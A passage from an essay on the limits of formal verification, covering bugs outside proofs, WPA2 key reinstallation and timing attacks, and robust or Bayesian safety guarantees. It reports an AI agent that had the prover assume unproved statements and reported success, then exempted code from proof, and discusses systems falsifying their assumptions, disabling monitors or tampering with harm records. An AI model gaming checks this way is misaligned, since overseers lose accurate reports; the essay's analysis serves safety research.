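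Several of the bugs came from ordinary events that the proofs assumed would not happen. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update. In Verdi, a server crashed when another fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function automatically generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs, so an omission can also make the verified part of a system fail.

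The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a test kit that tests these parts and not the verified code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

The tools have continued to fail. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny bogus proof of the theorem, which Lean displayed as checked. Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines. The bug that allowed this affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

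### A secure handshake on an insecure network

The WPA2 protocol has long protected most Wi-Fi connections. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, and both derive a fresh encryption key from them. Researchers published proof sketches for this handshake in 2005 and considered it secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt traffic.

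The encryption combines the key with a counter, which must never take the same value twice under one key. A phone sets the counter to zero when it installs the key. Radio messages can get lost, so the router resends its last handshake message if the phone doesn't confirm it. A phone that had already received the message then installed the same key again and reset the counter. An attacker could cause this deliberately by interfering with the exchange.

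Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) points out that both the handshake and the main encryption method had security proofs. The attack contradicts neither proof. The handshake did keep the key secret, and the encryption is secure as long as the counter never repeats. But the handshake's guarantee did not imply the encryption method's assumption about the counter. The analysis of the handshake ended once both sides had the key, so it left out what a device does with the key afterwards.

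The first repairs failed too. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their countermeasures would work, and IEEE, the standards body, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both their own countermeasures and IEEE's, partly by using messages that let a device save power. They concluded that preventing such attacks was harder than expected and recommended a formal model of the standard.

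Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, built a model that includes repeated messages, power saving, the separate key for broadcasts, and the encryption. Protocol models traditionally treat encryption as perfect, so that nobody can read a message without the key, but this model lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter value. Without countermeasures, the model exhibits the attacks of 2017 and 2018. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with some of the countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. The work took about one person-year, much of it to understand a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

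Power saving shows why a model's builders can't easily tell what is relevant. A user, or even an engineer, wouldn't expect it to affect secrecy, and it mattered only in combination with the repeated messages.

The old proof still had some value. The attack revealed neither the Wi-Fi password nor, in its general form, the fresh key. Manufacturers could also fix their devices with an update, and the updated devices still worked with unpatched ones. But users wanted private traffic, which required more than a secret key.

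### Attackers who can measure time

The model of WPA2 left out something the devices do, and proofs about operating systems have left out something an attacker can observe.

A modern processor saves time by guessing which way a program will branch and starting on the next instructions before it knows. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. According to the instruction set, the official description of what a processor does to registers and memory, the discarded instructions never ran. But they may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory. Later access to the same data takes less time, so an attacker who measures access times can infer something about secrets that the discarded instructions handled. Researchers disclosed two families of such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

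In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) note that the confidentiality proofs for seL4 and two other small systems, mCertiKOS and Komodo, cover the instruction set but not the circuits below it. In such a model, two runs with different secrets can look identical to an attacker while leaving different data in the cache. No improvement to the proof could reveal this, because the model has no cache. seL4's developers had stated that their theorem did not cover timing, so nobody refuted it. But the exclusion mattered a great deal, because Meltdown let ordinary programs on many processors read the operating system's memory.

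The kernel proofs still rule out every route that involves only registers and memory, such as a faulty permission check. Most attackers before 2018 looked for that kind of fault, and the protection against it does not depend on the processor's timing.

Designs for small devices have had similar problems. VRASED lets a remote party check which software a microcontroller is running, and its designers supplied machine-checked proofs. But in *Mind the Gap* (2022), Marton Bognar, Jo Van Bulck and Frank Piessens described attacks on it that exploited differences between the assumptions in the proofs and what the real device allowed. In *Cerisier* (2026), Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues observe that such systems have usually been verified one component at a time, which doesn't give a guarantee for the combined system. Their method proves properties of trusted programs together with untrusted ones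 that may run any code, so it needs no assumptions about the attacker's software. However, the machine in their proofs has only registers and memory, so the proofs also don't cover an attacker who can measure time.

### Where proved code meets the rest

The largest group of bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study was in unverified connecting code, and the same weakness has appeared in cryptographic libraries in everyday use.

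Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped develop two such libraries, describes the record of the older one, HACL*, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Its developers verified 245,000 lines of source code and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from them. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect this code to particular platforms. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in their specifications. More commonly, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that handles the order in which different processors store bytes.

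The newer library, libcrux, is the subject of a dispute. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in it and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter overflow, so that values repeated under the same key. The same condition made WPA2 insecure.

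Kobeissi places the other four in the specifications and proofs. They include a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation, and a false proof. In February 2026, Bhargavan had written that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, rejected this the same day or soon after in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bug, since a specification can be wrong while the code that runs is right. Even then, the proof doesn't show what users think it does, and a later version of the code could be wrong without anybody noticing.

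Both sides agree that a proof covers only part of a library and that users need to know which part. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but thinks the two projects differ greatly in how clearly they document the limits of their proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to Hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the language of its proofs. If the translation differs from the Rust code, the proof is about a different program from the one in the library.

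Connections between components can also fail when no code is missing. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI program has permission for each action. Its developers compared the running system with a formal specification on random inputs. On the 188th input, the system refused a command that the specification allowed. Each part of the system was correct by itself, but one part used a permission name that was not in the other's list. The mistake was harmless because the system refused unknown permissions. If the list had been of forbidden actions instead, the same mismatch would have let a forbidden action through.

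AI agents now write verified components, but errors can still enter through the specifications and the unverified code around them. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check the answers of solvers, which are complicated programs that search for solutions to logical problems. Independent reviews found defects that the agents' own tests had missed, both in the specifications and in code that was assumed to be correct. One spurious proof was accepted because of a defect at a connection between components. A checker may also reach the right verdict but print the wrong one if the printing code is unverified. No human had read the trusted parsers, which convert input files into a form the checkers can use.

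In all these cases, reviewers could tell from the proofs which parts they did not need to check. For HACL*, the connecting code is 1,800 lines, little more than 1% of the generated code, and a careful person can read that much.

### When the specification leaves something out

The specification may also omit something that users need. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* produced about 78,000 lines of security software, and the prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. For most of the software, these statements established only that the program would not crash or misuse memory. One program implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. It packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The program passed the standard tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

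The same project shows that an AI system can create omissions to succeed. When the agent couldn't prove some statements, it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success. The human supervisor noticed and added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then marked code in many places as exempt from proof. The developer couldn't ban all such exemptions because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs them. Human engineers usually leave something out because they overlooked it, but an agent rewarded when the prover accepts its work has a reason to leave out whatever is hard to prove.

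Fonseca and colleagues suggest finding gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. They changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, which could let a customer's payment go through twice, for example. The verifier accepted the changed version. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because their specification did not cover duplicates, but they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

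The method works only for functions that the program already has. It can reveal that a specification ignores duplicate requests if the programmers thought of duplicates and the specification writers did not. If neither group thought of them, the program has no duplicate handling to damage, so the method can't reveal the omission.

### Extending the model: Granite

After a failure, engineers can add the missing part to the model and prove the theorem again, as Cremers and colleagues did for WPA2. Extending a model can also uncover old bugs. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes how AI agents helped verify two parts of a trading platform, one that keeps its servers in agreement and one that does its financial arithmetic. They found four bugs in software that was already in use. One charged customers a trillion times too much in one kind of settlement, because two parts of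 the program used different scales. Earlier verified systems of this type had no model of the arithmetic, so their proofs could not have revealed such a bug. The wider coverage relies on combining results from several provers, and people have to judge whether a theorem in one matches the statement it is supposed to prove in another.

Granite extends the model to the feature that Spectre and Meltdown exploited. It is a method for proving that a processor's timing reveals nothing beyond a stated list of events, called a *leakage contract*. In the contract Lau and colleagues use, timing may depend on which way a program branches, which memory addresses it uses, whether it multiplies by zero, and a few other things. Programmers have to keep secrets out of these events, and the hardware has to ensure that nothing else affects the timing.

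Let $p$ be the public inputs and $s$ and $s'$ two possible secrets. Let $L_n$ be the events on the list during the first $n$ instructions, and $T_m$ what an observer can see on the processor's external wires during the first $m$ clock cycles. In the simplest case, without interrupts, the theorem states that for every $p$:

$$\big(\forall s, s', n:\ L_n(p,s) = L_n(p,s')\big) \ \Rightarrow\ \big(\forall s, s', m:\ T_m(p,s) = T_m(p,s')\big).$$

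If the listed events don't depend on the secret, then neither does anything the observer sees.

The proof uses an imaginary copy of the processor that works with dummy values instead of the secrets. Whenever a secret could affect a listed event, the copy receives that event from outside. Lau and colleagues prove that the processor and the copy always have the same timing. Since the copy has no access to the secrets, the secrets can affect the processor's timing only through the listed events.

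This approach covers speculative execution without mentioning any particular attack. If a wrongly guessed instruction took longer for one secret than for another, the copy could not reproduce the delay and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore also rules out undiscovered timing attacks that rely on what the observer can see on those wires, whereas a model that lists known attacks would need an update for each new one.

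Trying to prove the theorem also exposed an omission in the original contract. The contract left out writes to registers that determine where a program continues after an interrupt, even though the values written can affect timing. An earlier proof about software for the same type of processor had also left them out. Lau and colleagues could not complete their proof until they added these writes. A proof thus exposes an omission that causes a conflict between two layers of the model.

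Finally, they combined the hardware theorem with an automatic check of an encryption program, Salsa20, that an ordinary compiler had translated. The result is a single theorem about the program and the processor together. Users don't have to trust the compiler or even the leakage contract, which becomes an intermediate step in the proof. They still have to trust:

- the model of the memory system, which assumes that response times may depend on addresses but not on the stored data
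- the model of the outside world and the definition of what an observer can see
- the small core of the prover
- a program of about 200 lines that writes out the circuit in a standard hardware language.

The assumption about memory deserves the most attention, because real processors keep their caches there, and Lau and colleagues have not verified a cache. Their theorem also doesn't cover power consumption, timing differences within a clock cycle, or attackers with physical access. Their processor is small, running one program thread and implementing a subset of the RISC-V instructions. Others can build on it, though, since adding a branch predictor took less than a day and required no change to the specification.

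### Will attackers go where the model ends?

If the verified part of a system has no weaknesses, an attacker will focus on the rest, including anything the world model omits. An accidental repeat of a handshake message at the wrong moment might be rare, but an attacker could cause one at will. The risk from an omitted event can therefore be higher than its probability in normal operation suggests.

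Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, analysed 75 real attacks from 2014 to 2025 in which a security check worked as designed but did not establish what the system went on to assume. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, customers' computers correctly verified a signature showing that an update came from the company, but attackers had tampered with the software before the company signed it. Kim and colleagues excluded six of their 81 candidate incidents because the check was missing or broken. They did not choose the incidents at random, so their number doesn't indicate how common such attacks are. Most of the checks had no formal proof behind them, but a proof can also be correct without establishing everything the system assumes, and these cases show that attackers exploit such gaps.

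AI makes it easier to search for faults that a proof doesn't cover. The AI agent that tested lean-zip ran 16 testing programs in parallel and found the two faults outside the proof within a day. *Mjolnir* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that search for vulnerabilities in the software and circuits that a computer trusts when it starts up. Designers keep these parts small because everything else depends on them. In a test on one such program, Caliptra's core firmware, the system found 18 or 19 of 34 known security bugs, depending on the language model. With the better model, it confirmed 17 by demonstrating them. Keeping the trusted parts small therefore doesn't protect a computer if nobody has examined them well.

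The agents were worse at noticing what was missing. Many of the bugs they overlooked involved requirements in separate documents, or conditions that the hardware must preserve across restarts. An attacker with today's tools may have the same difficulty, but relying on this for long would be unwise.

The usual reply is that a small and explicit trusted base helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can run the same AI tools before they release the software, and they know from the proof where to use them. An attacker needs only one weakness, but in a system like seL4 the list of places to look fits on a page. Fonseca and colleagues' test kit found most of the bugs in its three systems by testing only such places. Defenders can then shorten the list by verifying the weak parts, which now takes much less work than it used to.

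I find this reply convincing for assumptions that somebody has written down. The list for seL4 included timing, so people could work on it for years before and after Spectre. For WPA2, nobody had listed an assumption about the repeated installation of a key, so no one could have decided to test or defend it. A longer list of trusted code would not have helped, because the omission was in the protocol description.

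Granite's approach offers some protection against unlisted attacks because it limits what an attacker can observe instead of listing what an attacker might do. This works because a chip has a known number of wires, so its designers can include them all in the model. An AI system that only returns a proof or a number also has a narrow output, which its designers could describe completely. For a system that talks to people, runs programs and places orders, nobody has a comparable list of the ways it can affect the world. A capable system working against the guarantee would search for the ones missing from the model.

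## Can a system be designed to lose its guarantees gradually?

A system that meets the specification "if $A$, then $P$" may do anything at all once $A$ is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, illustrate this with a controller that handles requests from two users:

- **Assumption:** the users never send requests at the same moment.
- **Guarantee:** the controller grants every request immediately and never grants two at once.

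If both users send a request at the same moment, the controller cannot keep its guarantee. A sensible controller would refuse one request and then carry on as before. But a controller that never grants another request also meets the specification, because the assumption has already failed. Human engineers would be unlikely to build that second controller. In *reactive synthesis*, however, a program constructs the controller automatically from the specification, and if it is also searching for a small circuit, it may well produce the controller that stops granting requests.

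A controller can even escape its obligations by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided no player gets injured, and then injures a player. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) reports a case with two robots. The controller steers one robot and assumes that the other will eventually move out of the way when the two are next to each other. From some positions, the first robot can trap the second, which makes the assumption false and leaves the controller with no further obligations. Ehlers and Raman changed the assumption so that it no longer required the second robot to move while that robot was in the top row. After this change, the controller could not force a violation from any position.

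A common form of synthesis forbids the controller from breaking a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. This prevents some of these tricks, but it does not limit what the controller does afterwards. Bloem and colleagues want a controller to keep meeting its guarantees as well as it can after a violation, to keep trying where it cannot be sure of success, and to help the environment satisfy the assumptions. They find that no existing approach does all three.

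### Surviving a fixed number of violations

A system is *$k$-resilient* if it keeps all its guarantees as long as at most $k$ violations of the assumptions occur between two undisturbed periods, each long enough for the system to recover. An ordinary conditional guarantee is the case $k = 0$.

Ehlers and Raman describe a delivery robot on a grid. Whenever it receives an order, it must eventually visit a certain region, and it must never hit an obstacle. The controller assumes that the robot moves as commanded. A glitch can move it to a wrong cell, but never by more than one cell in either direction. The region is one cell away from the obstacle, so the robot can survive one glitch there, but a second might cause a collision. If the robot has time to move back after the first glitch, it can survive another. The system is therefore 1-resilient.

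In the first analysis, however, the robot could tolerate five glitches. The specification allowed orders only after the robot signalled that it was ready, but did not require it ever to signal. A robot that never signals receives no orders and can stay away from the obstacle. After Ehlers and Raman added the missing requirement, the robot could tolerate only one glitch. A surprisingly high tolerance can thus be a sign that the specification lets the system avoid its job.

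A system that tolerates more violations of one assumption may tolerate fewer of another, so the designer may also have to choose between them. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that lists all the best combinations of tolerances. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) study the related problem of finding strategies that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible.

The guarantee still ends abruptly at violation $k+1$. This may be acceptable if glitches are rare and independent, but an attacker who can cause one glitch can often cause another.

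### Small violations and small failures

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, change what it means to satisfy a specification, so that a small violation of the assumption excuses only a small violation of the guarantee. Ordinary temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, gives "$p$ always holds" one of two values, true or false. Their version distinguishes four ways of being false:

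| Value of "always $p$" | When $p$ holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | At every moment |
| 0111 | At all but finitely many moments |
| 0011 | Infinitely often, though it also fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | At least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | Never |

The digits answer four questions: whether $p$ always holds, whether it always holds from some moment on, whether it holds again and again, and whether it ever holds. An implication from an assumption with value $a$ to a guarantee with value $b$ then has the value

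$$a \rightarrow b = \begin{cases} 1111 & \text{if } a \leq b, \\ b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

So the implication is true only if the guarantee does at least as well as the assumption.

Suppose exactly one of the two users sends a request each second, except for a single second in which both do. "Never two requests at once" then has the value 0111. A controller that refuses one request and carries on also breaks its guarantee only once, so its guarantee has the value 0111 too, and the implication is true. If the controller instead grants nothing from then on, its guarantee holds only for the finitely many seconds before the double request. That guarantee has the value 0001, which is less than 0111, so this controller fails the specification, whereas both controllers pass in ordinary logic.

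Designers can reuse specifications they have already written in ordinary temporal logic, without adding weights or penalties, but this takes more computation. A standard step in verification builds an automaton whose size normally grows roughly as $2^n$ for a formula with $n$ parts, and here it grows as $5^n$. For ten parts, that is about 9.8 million instead of 1,024.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that builds controllers in which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. The main weakness for safety is that "finitely many" could be a million. The property is an improvement for a controller that grants requests, because a refused user can try again. But if the guarantee is that a car never hits anyone, a single failure is a disaster. Other methods limit the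 ratio of guarantee failures to assumption violations, which gives a numerical bound, but the designer has to define how to count both. For irreversible harm, a buffer like the one input-to-state safety provides is more useful, because it can keep a small violation from causing any harm.

### How much can a finished system tolerate?

Engineers can also take a finished system and calculate which violations it would survive. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, start from a model of the environment with finitely many states and a list of possible transitions between them. A *deviation* $d$ is a set of extra transitions, such as a user pressing a key at the wrong time. If $E_d$ is the environment with these transitions added, $C$ the controller and $P$ the safety property, the system tolerates the deviation if

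$$E_d \parallel C \models P,$$

which means that the controller still ensures $P$ in the changed environment. A system may tolerate each of two deviations but not both together, so the result is generally a list of the largest sets it can tolerate. Even the small example that Meira-Góes and colleagues use to explain the method has three.

Checking every set separately is rarely possible. A model with five states and four actions has $5 \times 4 \times 5 = 100$ conceivable transitions, so there are up to $2^{100}$ deviations. The algorithm instead starts with an environment that allows every transition and works out which it must remove to keep the system safe, much like the game used to build a shield. In the worst case, this still takes exponential time.

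Their main case study is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In the model, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready", and types "b" to fire. An X-ray beam must never fire unless a part called the flattener is in place. Standard verification shows that both the Therac-25 and the Therac-20, an older machine without that history of accidents, meet this requirement as long as the nurse follows the procedure.

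The two machines tolerate different mistakes. Both remain safe if the nurse presses Enter repeatedly after choosing a mode. But suppose the nurse types "e" by mistake, then uses the arrow key to go back and correct it to "x". In the Therac-20, a hardware lock prevents the beam from firing until the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-25 has no such lock, so a nurse who works quickly can fire an unflattened X-ray beam at the patient. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the model of the terminal so that it ignores all keys until the flattener is in place. With this change, the modeled Therac-25 tolerated exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20.

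The analysis found the dangerous sequence without anyone listing it as a possible mistake, a considerable advantage over ordinary verification. But the researchers built the model long after the accidents and included the time the flattener needs to rotate. If they had treated the rotation as instantaneous, the analysis would have missed the flaw. A deviation only adds transitions between states already in the model, so the method cannot discover the effect of a state the model leaves out, such as the closed glass door in the warehouse.

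For physical systems, the same idea applies to quantities. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter values for which the system still meets its specification. Take a car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes fully when its sensor shows an obstacle 15 metres away. If the brakes slow it by $b$ and the sensor overestimates the distance by $s$, the car stops in time if

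$$\frac{10^2}{2b} + s \ \leq\ 15.$$

With braking of 5 m/s², the car can tolerate a sensor error of 5 metres. With 4 m/s², it can tolerate only 2.5 metres, and with about 3.3 m/s² none at all. Testing the brakes and the sensor separately would make the car look safer than it is when both are poor.

### A full rulebook and a smaller core

A weaker guarantee should survive more violated assumptions than a stronger one, so in Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the car falls back from its full rulebook to a smaller core of rules. The rulebook ranks the rules, and each rule can take whatever mathematical form suits it. The design can also include several levels of backup system, each with its own specification and world model.

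With two levels, the car has to satisfy

$$(A_{\text{full}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{full}}) \ \wedge\ (A_{\text{core}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{core}}),$$

where $A_{\text{core}}$ is the weaker assumption and $P_{\text{core}}$ the weaker guarantee. The full rulebook might assume clear lane markings and other drivers who obey the law. The core might require only that the car hits nothing while it is moving, and assume only a minimum braking force and a maximum speed for everything nearby. If snow covers the lane markings, the car may drift across them, but the guarantee against collisions remains.

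The core limits the car even while all the stronger assumptions hold. Suppose the full rulebook assumes braking of 5 m/s², and the core assumes only 2 m/s² to allow for ice. On a dry road, a car travelling at 10 m/s could come within 10 metres of a stationary obstacle and still stop. But if those last 10 metres are icy, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the core guarantee fails even though its own assumption holds. To offer both guarantees, the car must always keep 25 metres free at that speed, or slow to about 6.3 m/s before it comes within 10 metres. The stronger assumptions can therefore make the car more comfortable and law-abiding, but they can't reduce the margin the core requires.

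The designer also has to choose a core guarantee that actually depends on weaker assumptions. In another case study, Meira-Góes and colleagues examined a voting machine and a corrupt official who tries to change a vote after the voter has left the booth too early. One property forbade the official from selecting a candidate, pressing the vote button or confirming a choice, while a weaker one forbade only the confirmation. The machine tolerated the same deviations for both, so weakening the guarantee did not make it more robust.

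Software might eventually find suitable weaker guarantees. Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, asks how to weaken a property automatically when the system has degraded. For example, "the aircraft can land in high or low wind" might become "the aircraft can land in low wind". The weakened property must hold in the degraded system and still be useful. Keeping it useful is the difficult part, because a property that permits everything always holds. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses the problem for GR(1) specifications, a class that synthesis tools often use.

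### Guarantees that expire

Like Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a guarantee expire, so that the system must pass verification again or stop. Proofs about short periods are easier, since fewer things can happen. Expiry also helps when an assumption becomes false without anyone noticing, because the guarantee still runs out. For example, if every renewal includes a check of the road map, a car with a daily certificate can rely on an outdated map for at most a day, compared with up to a week for a car with a weekly certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, which is a good reason not to let a guarantee run indefinitely.

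The renewal must use new evidence about the world, because running the verifier again on the old model would renew the certificate even if that model was wrong. The proof must also cover the stop. A proof for ten minutes of motorway driving would have to include finding a place to pull over.

Shutting down an AI system doesn't undo the effects of what it has already done. Suppose a system designs a drug during a one-week deployment, and the drug causes cancer ten years later. A proof that nobody comes to harm during that week would be correct, but it wouldn't rule out the cancer. Even for a short deployment, the specification has to cover the consequences for as long as they matter.

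### Hedging over many theories

A system can consider many models from the start instead of switching to a weaker one when the main one fails. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that rejects an action if any plausible theory of the world predicts too much harm. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. An action that even the most pessimistic member considers safe enough is therefore safe enough to take.

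The guardrail does not listen to every member equally. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, and the data turn this into a *posterior* probability by favouring theories that predicted them well. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability, and $I^\alpha$ the set of theories that remain. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following holds at all times and for every action:

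$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \ \leq\ \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory are unlikely to count heavily against it. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, the posterior stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. Because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always remains in the set. The theorem doesn't require independent data, which is important because an AI system's actions affect what it observes next.

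Suppose that three theories remain and that they make different predictions about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is about 0.25%. If these were the only candidates from the start and had equal priors, a 99% guarantee would allow $\alpha$ to be just below 0.0033. The third theory would drop out, and the bound would be 1%. But if the three remain from 1,000 equally likely candidates, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00001. The third theory then stays in, and the bound is 60%. The more candidates the designers include as a precaution, the longer improbable ones can affect the guardrail's bound.

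Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features increase the reward. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, and each is a theory with the same prior. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

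The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, which kept both explosions and reward low, but it rarely rejected anything when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing above about 0.001, so in this experiment the guarantee was available only when the guardrail was very cautious. For large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

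Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The more serious condition is that the candidates must include the true theory. In the experiment they always did, because the list contained every possibility. If no candidate in the warehouse robot's list includes transparent objects, all of them may predict that the path through the glass door is clear, and then choosing the most pessimistic one doesn't help. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data. They also note that a neural network would probably have to estimate the probabilities, and that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

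The method offers a defence against tampering. One theory might define harm as people getting hurt, and another as the system *recording* that people got hurt. Both predict the same data as long as the recording works, so that data cannot distinguish them. A guardrail that chose the most probable theory might pick the second, under which disabling the recorder is not harmful. With a sufficiently small $\alpha$, the method's guardrail is very likely to keep both theories until the recording first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

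Bengio's group has since developed the idea into a design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that keeps many explanations of the data and favours simple ones that fit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then ask whether training could produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. They prove that, under their assumptions,

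$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \ \leq\ C \cdot R.$$

At any given level of training error, at most a fraction $R$ of the possible predictors are dangerous, and $C$ limits how much training can increase this fraction. The argument for a small $R$ is that causing a major disaster would take many coordinated wrong answers. $C$ is expected to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

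This result covers a danger that the 2024 theorem doesn't, but it still requires the condition on the candidates. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the prior and the data, rather than to the truth. They write that whether this reasoner would recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and the glass door problem is entirely a mistake of this kind.

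### Leaving probabilities unspecified

A Bayesian system gives every possibility a probability, including those nobody has evidence about. *Imprecise probability* lets a model leave some of these probabilities unspecified. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under every distribution the model allows, as with robust MDPs and Dalrymple and colleagues' set-valued models of human behaviour.

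Suppose a car's planned manoeuvre has a 20% chance of causing a crash if the road is icy, and no chance otherwise. If a Bayesian model gives ice a probability of 1%, the risk of a crash is 0.2%. If the engineers can say only that the probability of ice is between 0 and 10%, the risk could be as high as 2%. If they assume nothing about the probability, they have to allow for a risk of 20%. More data can lower that 20% only if the engineers add an assumption that connects the data to today's road.

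A partial theory can be true even when no true complete theory is available. A complete theory of traffic has to assign a probability to everything that every pedestrian might do, and it is almost certainly wrong somewhere. The theory "nobody runs faster than 15 m/s" leaves those probabilities open and may be correct. A system that hedges over partial theories needs one of them to be true, but it doesn't need any of them to describe the whole world. This requirement is much easier to believe than the condition in Bengio and colleagues' theorem.

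For the warehouse robot, a partial theory could state that the scanner detects all opaque objects and leave open whether anything transparent is in the way. The theory remains true after the warehouse installs the glass door. But because it allows for glass anywhere, the robot can't prove that any path is clear. To move at all, the robot needs a touch sensor and a speed low enough for a collision to be harmless. That design would be sound, but somebody would first have to realise that a path could be blocked even when the scanner detects nothing.

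### What each design still assumes

Every one of these designs replaces an assumption with a weaker one, and its value depends on how believable that weaker assumption is:

| Design | What may fail | What must still be true |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-resilience | Up to $k$ assumptions in quick succession | Further violations wait until the system has recovered |
| Robust temporal logic | Assumptions, any finite number of times | The violations end, and people can accept the failures they cause |
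| Environmental tolerance | Anything in the calculated set | The model contains every state that matters |
| Layered guarantees | All assumptions except those of the core | The core's assumptions hold, and the system has kept the margin they require |
| Limited periods | Anything that does no harm before the next check | The check uses new evidence, stopping is safe, and no serious harm appears later |
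| Bayesian bound | Any theory except the true one | The true theory is a candidate with enough prior probability |
| Imprecise probability | Any estimate that the model leaves open | The truth lies within the set |

For irreversible harm, a layered design with a very simple core seems the most promising, because people can directly test an assumption such as a minimum braking force. An expiry date is a useful addition because it is the only one of these measures that works even if nobody foresaw what would change. It helps much less against a sudden failure, which can do damage long before the next check.

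If the AI system might gain from a failed assumption, as the robot that trapped its neighbour did, the last remaining assumption should be believable and also impossible for the system to make false. A car's software can't change the friction of the road, but it may be able to switch off the monitor, postpone the expiry date or influence the evidence for its own renewal.

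## Do these methods work for AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent that books flights or manages files acts through *tool calls*. The language model writes the name of a function and its arguments, such as "send this file to this address", and an ordinary program carries out the call. That program can first check the call against a policy, which makes it a kind of shield.

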